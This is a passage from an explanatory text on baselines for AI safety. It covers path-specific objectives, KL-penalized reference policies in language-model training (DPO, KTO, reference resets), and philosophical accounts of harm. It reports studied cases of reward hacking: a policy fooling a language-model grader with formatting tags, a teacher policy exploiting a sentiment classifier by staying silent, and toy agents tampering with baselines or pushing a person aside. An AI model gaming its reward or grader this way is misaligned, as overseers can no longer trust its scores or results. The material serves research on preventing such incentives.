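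Let $a$ be a possible action, $\bar{a}$ a default action, and $Z_a$ the delicate part as it would develop after $a$. An ordinary agent maximizes the expected total reward $E[\mathcal{U}(a, Z_a)]$. With a path-specific objective, the agent instead maximizes

$$E\big[\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\big],$$

so the training process scores every action as if the delicate part had developed as it would after the default. Changing the delicate part no longer affects the score, and the agent has no incentive to control it.

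Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the training process scores the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the agent acts randomly one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, because the objective removes the incentive to change the person's position but still lets the agent respond to it.

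In the reservoir example, the delicate part could be the data and parameters of the model that computes the baseline. If the default is an honest survey, the expected penalty for a level of 80 is 10 whether the agent orders the survey, avoids it or tampers with the results. If the default is no survey and the baseline is the average forecast, the penalty is 0 in all three cases. Either default removes the incentive to influence the baseline, but someone still has to choose the default, which is itself a baseline.

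Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. The most principled is to simulate it under a trusted policy, and they interpret Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy this way. A designer who can't simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it fixed. On this account, a frozen model is the crudest version of a path-specific objective. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, so a designer can't safely produce it with a model that the agent's data have shaped.

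The method removes good incentives along with bad ones. If the designer also treats the sluice gate as delicate, the agent gains nothing by either weakening or repairing it. The agent in the ice-cream example likewise has no reason to help somebody out of the river.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated systems that recommend articles to users, who become more interested in a topic when they see articles about it. An ordinary system gains from making its users' tastes more predictable. Treating those tastes as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating a trusted policy worked slightly better than the two simpler estimates. But the tastes still drifted under all three, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.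 The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

A learned baseline may not be stable in this sense. A useful agent seldom does nothing, so its ordinary work can leave the baseline inaccurate even if the agent has no incentive to distort it.

The estimates are also hard to check. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't determine path-specific effects over more than one time step, because nobody can observe the agent's action and the default action's delicate state in the same history. A simulator can compute both, but its answer is only as accurate as its model. The designer also has to draw a causal graph and decide which parts are delicate. An ontology change may remove variables from that graph, and the designer then has to redraw it before the agent's incentives are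 clear.

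## Reference policies in the training of language models

The baselines in the previous sections describe states of the world, or what an agent could achieve from them. Engineers who train language models usually compare the model's behaviour with a reference policy instead. This policy describes how the model would ordinarily respond, and the engineers penalize the model for responding differently.

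A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy that gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Engineers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then use reinforcement learning. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that maximizes them can drift towards odd responses that score well but nobody wants. Researchers call this reward hacking.

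To limit it, engineers keep a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$J(\pi) = E_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as a source of fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appeared in de Blanc's method for translating between models. For two policies it is

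$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

measured in units called nats when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the reference gives one answer to a question with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 0.11 nats, and one that always gives the second has a divergence of 2.30 nats. If the policy ever gives an answer that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite. The penalty is therefore much larger for new behaviour than for the loss of old behaviour.

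### Comparing actions instead of outcomes

A policy baseline does not require a forecast of the world without the agent. Suppose a reservoir agent's reference policy opens the gate on 10% of days. An agent that opens it every day incurs a penalty of 2.30 nats a day, whether the reservoir is full or nearly empty. The penalty stays the same if the agent revises its world model to include a leak in the dam. For a language model, an engineer can calculate the log ratio for any sampled response by running both policies on the same text.

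The drawback is that the penalty doesn't depend on an action's consequences. If the leak makes it dangerous to open the gate at all, an agent that keeps opening it on 10% of days incurs no penalty. Adding the word "not" to medical advice may change its log-probability only slightly, while a harmless rewording may change it a lot.

The log ratio depends on the response, so unlike the baseline $b(s)$ in policy-gradient training, it doesn't cancel out. Changing the reference policy therefore changes which policy is best.

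### The best policy and the effect of resetting

The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. Leave out the prompt $x$ to shorten the notation, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ makes the reference policy cancel:

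$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

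Now suppose the engineer trains the policy to its optimum, makes that optimum the new reference, and trains again with the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the example with two answers, suppose the second answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of the second answer start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by $e \approx 2.72$.

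| Round | Probability of the second answer | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The policy ends up one nat from where it began, but the three penalized divergences add up to only 0.31. With more rounds, the probability of the second answer approaches 1 for any value of $\beta$. People have a similar problem, called shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as normal.

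In Bayesian terms, resetting the reference policy counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the second answer is no better and the reward model has overrated it by 1, three rounds raise its probability to 0.69 because of that single error. New evidence would justify moving the policy further. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, a 2025 paper on models that interpret images, covers the case where each stage has its own reward $r_t$. The exponent is then the sum of the rewards divided by $\beta$, so errors that differ between stages can partly cancel out.

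Some engineers move the reference gradually instead of resetting it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a moving average of the policy's past parameters and derive how far it trails the current policy. Suppose the reward pushes a parameter by a constant amount $g$ at each step, the penalty pulls it back by a fraction $c$ of its distance from the reference, and the reference closes a fraction $m$ of that distance. The distance then settles at

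$$\frac{g}{m + c}.$$

With a fixed reference, $m$ is zero and the policy stops moving at a distance of $g/c$ from the reference. If $m$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the distance from the reference is half as large, but the policy keeps moving at half the speed it would have without a penalty. A moving reference therefore slows the policy but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

### Experiments with updated references

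The earlier experiments mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's log ratios can serve as rewards.

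In ordinary DPO, the reference stays fixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated it during training, either by mixing in some of the current policy at every step (a soft update) or by replacing it with the current policy at set intervals (a hard update). They applied both updates to DPO and to the related methods IPO and KTO. The table gives the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer to a standard one, adjusted for length. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and the second was already instruction-tuned.

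| Model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the set-up of another group's paper and took the figures for fixed references from it, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. The gains were also less consistent elsewhere. When they trained a 12-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, both kinds of update did slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

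They also compared policies at equal distances from the original model. Fixed and updated references gave responses of similar quality at small distances, but quality fell sooner with a fixed reference as the distance grew. Reducing $\beta$ also let the policy move further, but did not bring the same improvement.

ProRL (2025) applied hard resets to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimizer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer work, such training usually stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. The penalty is designed to stop the policy from moving too far from the reference, so resetting the reference makes sense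 only if the designer trusts the reward further from the starting point.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared fixed, reset and absent reference policies in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the table, the figures for summaries and instructions are how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response. The judge was a stronger reward model for summaries and a GPT-4.1 model for instructions. The maths figures are the share of school problems answered correctly. In one version of the maths task, a program checked the answers during training, and in the other, a small language model graded them.

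| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No reference | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | – | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | – | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | – | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | – | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
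| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |
| Maths, program checks, Qwen 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – |
| Maths, program checks, Qwen 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – |
| Maths, model grades, Qwen 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – |
| Maths, model grades, Qwen 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – |

Resets clearly helped three of the four models that wrote summaries. In instruction-following, they made little difference in the two smaller models and gave worse results in the largest. Updating the reference in DPO helped little, changing the results for summaries by less than 2 points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains less because it has no reward model to exploit, but that would not explain the large gains in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

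The results for summaries are surprising because the derivation implies that resetting should give nothing that a smaller $\beta$ could not. Ackermann and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, and much smaller ones with a fixed reference. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as a single round at 0.06, which was among the values they tried for Pythia 1B with a fixed reference. But no constant $\beta$ with a fixed reference did as well as resetting. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives the same optimum as resetting in every round. This did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resetting.

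The formula describes only the policy that training would reach if it converged. Ackermann and colleagues found that soon after each reset, the reward rose quickly and the policy's gradients were large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the responses the policy was producing. They think the policy had settled in a region where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and that such regions contain fewer of the reward model's errors. The next round starts from that region, and the new reference keeps the policy close to it. A longer interval between resets generally helped, but took many more training steps.

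In Zhang and Ba's experiments, a moving average raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on olympiad maths problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. It also raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine from 31.2% to 34.8%. Their best result on the search task, 42.5%, also depended on changing how they calculated the penalty. They calculated the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the rest, instead of estimating all of it from the one token the model sampled.

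The choice of deviation measure mattered at least as much as the choice of reference. WARP, an older method that also uses a moving average, penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens in the response, and it scored only 10.6% on the search task. Reversing the divergence, so that it penalizes the policy for dropping tokens that are likely under the reference, raised the score from 36.4% to 42.3% when Zhang and Ba added no other incentive for varied responses.

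### Training without a reference

Whether a policy needs a reference depends largely on how easily it can exploit the reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments, the policy did well without a reference when a program checked the answers. When a language model graded them, the larger policy learned to raise its reward by adding brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A fixed reference prevented this collapse. The researchers did not tune $\beta$ for maths, so the fixed reference might have done better on the program-checked task with a different value.

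A policy can also be restrained without a reference. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training directly towards flat regions. This gave the best results on all three instruction models (18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%) and raised the larger maths model's accuracy to 67.8% with the same language model as grader. They warn that training with this penalty could also settle on a response that the reward model wrongly rates highly, if small changes don't affect the rating.

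Removing every restraint on the policy is riskier. When Zhang and Ba updated all of a model's parameters, they needed at least a small KL penalty to keep training from collapsing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how DPO without a reference can degenerate similarly, as the policy assigns extreme probabilities to some responses. The survey also covers Contrastive Preference Optimization, which drops the reference by training on an upper bound of the DPO loss.

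### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but people often give feedback on only one, such as a thumbs up or down. The unknown constant in the reward then has nothing to cancel against. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, deal with this by measuring each response from a reference point, as in prospect theory. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, starts with the log ratio

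$$\ell(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses, which is its KL divergence from the reference policy. The value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \kappa_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\ell(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \kappa_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

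where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, and $\kappa_D$ and $\kappa_U$ weight the two kinds of example. Training raises this value by making desirable responses more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

The method therefore combines a frozen baseline with a recomputed one. The reference policy stays the same, but $z_0$ changes with every policy update. If an update raises the probability of good responses in a crude way that also moves the policy further from the reference policy in general, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. To make progress, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good responses.

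The reference point also affects how much the policy learns from each example, because the logistic curve is steepest at its centre. With $\beta = 1$ and $\ell = 3$, raising $z_0$ from 0 to 3 increases the slope from 0.05 to 0.25, which gives the same example five times as much influence.

Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $z_0$ as a constant when they calculate each update, so the updates don't directly train the policy to lower it. Sampling new responses to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing each prompt with the response to another prompt in the same batch. They average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They defend the estimate's bias by noting that people also judge what is normal from the examples that come to mind.

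As in prospect theory, the value function has a reference point, and sensitivity diminishes in both directions. But Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training unstable, and they left out the weighting of probabilities. By default, both $\kappa$ weights are 1, so there is no loss aversion. A log ratio one unit above the reference point raises the value of a desirable response by as much as a ratio one unit below lowers it. For most benchmarks they even recommend giving desirable examples up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people weight losses 2.25 times as much as gains. The weights also depend on whether a response is labelled desirable or undesirable, not on which side of the reference point it falls.

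Another difference is that the gains and losses are changes in log-probability, which users never see. The reference point is most like the expectations in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, because it is the average of what the policy would produce. Unlike those expectations, though, it adjusts immediately rather than with a lag.

To test the design, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed one part at a time and scored the resulting models on school maths problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

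| Training method | School maths | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO without the reference policy | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The curve matters more than the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that it helps because real feedback contains mislabelled examples, which often lie far out on the curve, where it is too flat for them to affect the policy much. This flatness can also keep the policy from learning from difficult examples when it should. Because the suggested explanation does not depend on psychology, the method's success is weak evidence that people judge responses in the way prospect theory describes.

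### A learned predictor as the reference

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty gives little assurance in practice, although it seems to guarantee that the policy will never do anything the reference would never do. The reference is a model trained to predict the people whose behaviour the designer trusts, and a careful predictor seldom assigns any action zero probability.

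1. Training makes the predictor assign reasonable probabilities to what people do. It doesn't guarantee that everything the predictor considers possible is something people would do. If people never take a certain action and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.01, a policy that copies the predictor exactly has a divergence of zero from it and an infinite divergence from the people.
2. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good predictor has to allow for many kinds of behaviour, including some that people would never show.
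3. Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, because a good predictor gives simple hypotheses more weight.
4. Maximizing reward is simple to describe, even if the actions it leads to are elaborate.
5. A policy trained by reward can therefore find such behaviour and adopt it at little cost.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. A hypothesis whose shortest program has $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. Let $E$ be an event that has never occurred. For each hypothesis about people, there is another that agrees with it until $E$ occurs and predicts near-perfect reward maximization afterwards. Nothing the predictor has seen can distinguish the two. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the predictor $\xi$ must give any sequence of actions $a$ after $E$ a probability of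 at least

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi_{\max}(a),$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the reward-maximizing policy. Taking logarithms shows that the total divergence of $\pi_{\max}$ from the predictor is at most $\Delta$ bits, however long the agent goes on acting. The extra length $\Delta$ covers a description of the reward, a description of $E$, a number that the search for a good policy needs, and a constant. If it comes to 20 bits, the divergence is at most about 14 nats.

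With $\beta = 0.1$, this reduces the agent's total reward by at most 1.4 points. If maximizing reward adds an extra 0.01 points per step, the gain offsets the largest possible reduction after 140 steps.

More training data helps little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so $E$ becomes harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

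They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, which served as the reference policy and also played a student. They trained a policy to play a teacher, rewarding it according to how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. They limited the total divergence from the reference to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, and many such exchanges fit in one conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the two policies in 89% and 85% of comparisons.

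A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. If they are right, the policy diverged more from real people's behavior than from the model that predicts it.

Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more, so staying silent added very little divergence. The reference policy behaves like the stepwise inaction baseline, because it predicts the next action from a situation that the agent's earlier actions have created. As with a frozen world model, freezing the reference doesn't prevent this. Making conversations longer without raising the divergence limit did not reduce the share of silent replies, and at a limit of 20 nats the share increased. Cohen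 and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence, because behaviour can change completely while the average divergence per token stays small.

Several of the argument's assumptions may not hold. The theorem concerns a predictor that no computer can run. A real language model has a limited set of hypotheses, and nobody knows how closely its preferences among them follow program length. The experiment supports the claim that such a model is slow to rule out simple behaviour and that a trained policy exploits this. It doesn't test whether maximizing reward is simple enough to benefit, because silence is simple whatever the reward. The evidence also comes from one task and a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one run because its policy had learned too little.

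The theorem also shows only that a reward-maximizing policy with a small penalty exists. The agent still has to find it, and Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure. The argument also matters only where near-maximal reward is undesirable. This is plausible for a reward that an agent could seize control of, and the maths policy that fooled its grader is a mild example, but it's less of a worry when a program checks the answers. These objections make the failure less certain for a particular system, but they don't restore the original guarantee, and an engineer who relies on them needs evidence about that system.

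Choosing another measure of distance would not help. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, a policy could take a disastrous action 5% of the time even if the reference never took it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely.

One proposal is to use a pessimistic predictor as the reference policy. It keeps every plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible, and one gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 1 and 0. Averaging the hypotheses gives the second action a probability of 0.05, so a policy that always takes it has a divergence of only about 3 nats. The pessimistic predictor gives the actions 0.9 and 0, which rules out the second, and assigns the remaining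 0.1 to asking a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people whose actions are being predicted, the pessimistic probabilities of those actions are never higher than the true ones, so a limit on divergence from the predictor also limits divergence from the people.

The rule resembles keeping the most demanding of several baselines and has a similar drawback, because the agent can do nothing without asking for help if the hypotheses disagree enough. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody has found a practical way to build such a predictor. A group of separately trained models might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same possibility.

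## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

An engineer can choose a reference policy simply because it makes training work, but a patient who asks whether a treatment harmed her wants a true answer, and that answer also depends on a baseline. Philosophers most often use the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this as a comparison with the closest possible world in which the event does not occur, which is roughly the one that otherwise differs least from ours.

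An agent has to use its world model to predict what would have happened otherwise. Harm then resembles an impact penalty that counts only losses, except that it measures how well a person fares instead of the state of her surroundings. According to *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2018), the philosopher Ben Bradley considers this comparative account the most plausible one available but fatally flawed.

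### Assassins, golf clubs and future people

The counterfactual account can understate harm when the victim would have suffered the same fate anyway, a problem philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician dead, and a second assassin would have killed her a moment later if the first had not fired. On the counterfactual account, the first assassin did her almost no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a military example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A drone has to choose whether to bomb a camp, and there are two close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to massacre them. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died either way, but the drone surely harmed them.

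The verdict also depends on how much the judge knows. If investigators learn about the second assassin a year later, they must reclassify a grave harm as a trivial one under this account, although the first assassin's conduct has not changed. An initial inaction baseline has the same problem, since a robot can smash a vase without penalty if another robot was about to smash it.

The best reply holds fixed the fact that the second assassin never fired and removes only the first shot, in which case the politician lives. Theories of causation already do this to explain why the first shot plainly caused her death even though she would have died without it. Among other repairs, Immerman defends a modified version of the counterfactual account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that the original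 account goes wrong by testing every act in the same way, when each situation makes only some alternatives relevant. Philosophers still disagree about whether any repair works in every case.

The account also has trouble with failures to benefit. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Defenders can reply that the comparison needs a sensible default, and Robin had no reason to expect clubs. Beckers and colleagues add that if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, not giving him a set might well count as harm. They make the same point about tips, which waiters depend on in the United States but many in Europe do not expect. This reply is convincing, but the default now includes a judgement about what people are entitled to, which the counterfactual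 comparison can't supply.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who owe their existence to the act being evaluated. Suppose a town uses up its reservoir over a century. The cheap water changes where people live and whom they meet, so after several generations no one alive would otherwise have been born. Their lives are hard but worth living. None of them would have been better off under a more careful policy, so on the counterfactual account the policy harmed none of them.

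One reply is to accept this and say the town did wrong by choosing a future in which people live worse than other people would have lived in their place. Another is to compare conditions instead of policies. The policy caused a water shortage, and each person would have been better off without the shortage, so the policy harmed them by causing it. The second reply still counts these people as victims, but its baseline is a life that no policy open to the town could have given them, so a world model that only predicts the results of available actions doesn't include it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* answers objections based on both non-identity and failures to benefit, so not everyone shares Bradley's view that the account is beyond repair.

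### Other baselines for harm

The most obvious alternative is to compare a person with her earlier self. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version in which an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. On this view, the first assassin harms the politician, and Batman does not harm Robin. But suppose a thief destroys the medicine that would have cured a patient tomorrow. The patient is no worse off than she was yesterday, so this baseline misses what most people would call a serious harm.

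On a contrastive account, which Alastair Norcross defends, an act is harmful only relative to some alternative, which is usually clear from the context of the conversation. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot. The shooting is harmful compared with nobody shooting her, but almost harmless compared with leaving her to the second assassin. Requiring people to state their baseline avoids many puzzles, but a court would still need some other way to decide which baseline to use.

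Non-comparative accounts of harm do not use a baseline. Elizabeth Harman proposes that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death is enough to harm them, whatever would have happened otherwise. Seana Shiffrin similarly counts a broken arm as a harm even when a rescuer broke it while pulling a drowning person from a river. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed them, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad condition. Harman can answer that she offers only a sufficient condition for harm, but she then needs another condition to cover the theft.

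| Account | First assassin | Clubs withheld | Future people in the dry town | Half a jackpot stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | almost no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Earlier state | harm | no harm | no earlier state to compare | harm |
| Contrastive | depends on the contrast | depends on the contrast | depends on the contrast | depends on the contrast |
| Non-comparative | harm | no harm | harm if the shortage causes illness | needs a further condition |

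Bradley concludes from such conflicts that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts. A designer could follow his advice by giving an agent a utility function that doesn't mention harm. Richens and colleagues argue that this would omit something people care about.

### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. They say doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

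To express the difference, they use a structural causal model. In such a model, the action $a$, the context $x$ and some hidden background factors $e$ together determine the outcome, so $y = f(a, x, e)$. To find out what would have happened to a particular patient, one first uses her actual outcome to infer her hidden factors, then changes the action and leaves those factors alone. Let $\bar{a}$ be a default action, $U$ the person's utility and $Y_{\bar{a}}$ the outcome she would have had under the default. The harm that action $a$ caused, given the outcome $y$, is

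$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a,x,y\big)\, \max\big\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big\}.$$

The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. The default need not be inaction. Someone studying a drug might use a placebo as the default, and a court considering negligence might use the standard treatment.

In the example, survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. Half the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, all independently. Treatment 1 kills nobody who was robust, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments, which is also how far each raises the survival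 rate above 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid \bar{a}] = E[\text{benefit}] - E[\text{harm}].$$

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, one can subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the weight given to it, as a designer subtracts an impact penalty from reward.

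The harm penalty differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an average return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. It can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, add a guaranteed \$10 to the return, or cancel the investment and hand back \$80. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the \$10, however large the penalty. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats market losses like losses it caused. A harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20 if $\lambda$ is below about 11.9 and otherwise adds the \$10, so it never makes the owner worse off on average.

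The main theorem concerns factual objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Suppose the possible utilities of the default and two other actions overlap, so that none of the three is better than another regardless of the outcome. Then for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrained after the change.

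The proof constructs two environments in which each action has the same distribution of outcomes, but which of two equally useful actions is more harmful depends on the environment. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both environments, so it can't favour the less harmful action in both. An agent that learns only from outcomes can't tell the environments apart either, so the proposed remedy, a harm penalty, helps only if the agent has some other reason to trust its causal model.

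### Causing someone to fall below a default

Beckers and colleagues build on a theory of actual causation, which defines when one particular event caused another. Their causal model has an outcome $O$, a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and a default utility $d$. Suppose the event $X = x$ happened and the outcome was $o$. Then $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$ if:

- $X = x$ and $O = o$ both happened;
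- there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they had kept their actual values, changing $x$ to $x'$ would have changed the outcome to $o'$; and
- no smaller part of the event would have been enough.

The event harms the person if $u(o) < d$ and, for some $x'$ and some $o'$ with $u(o') > u(o)$, the event caused $o$ rather than $o'$ in this sense. It strictly harms her if, in addition, switching to $x'$ with nothing held fixed would not have left her even worse off.

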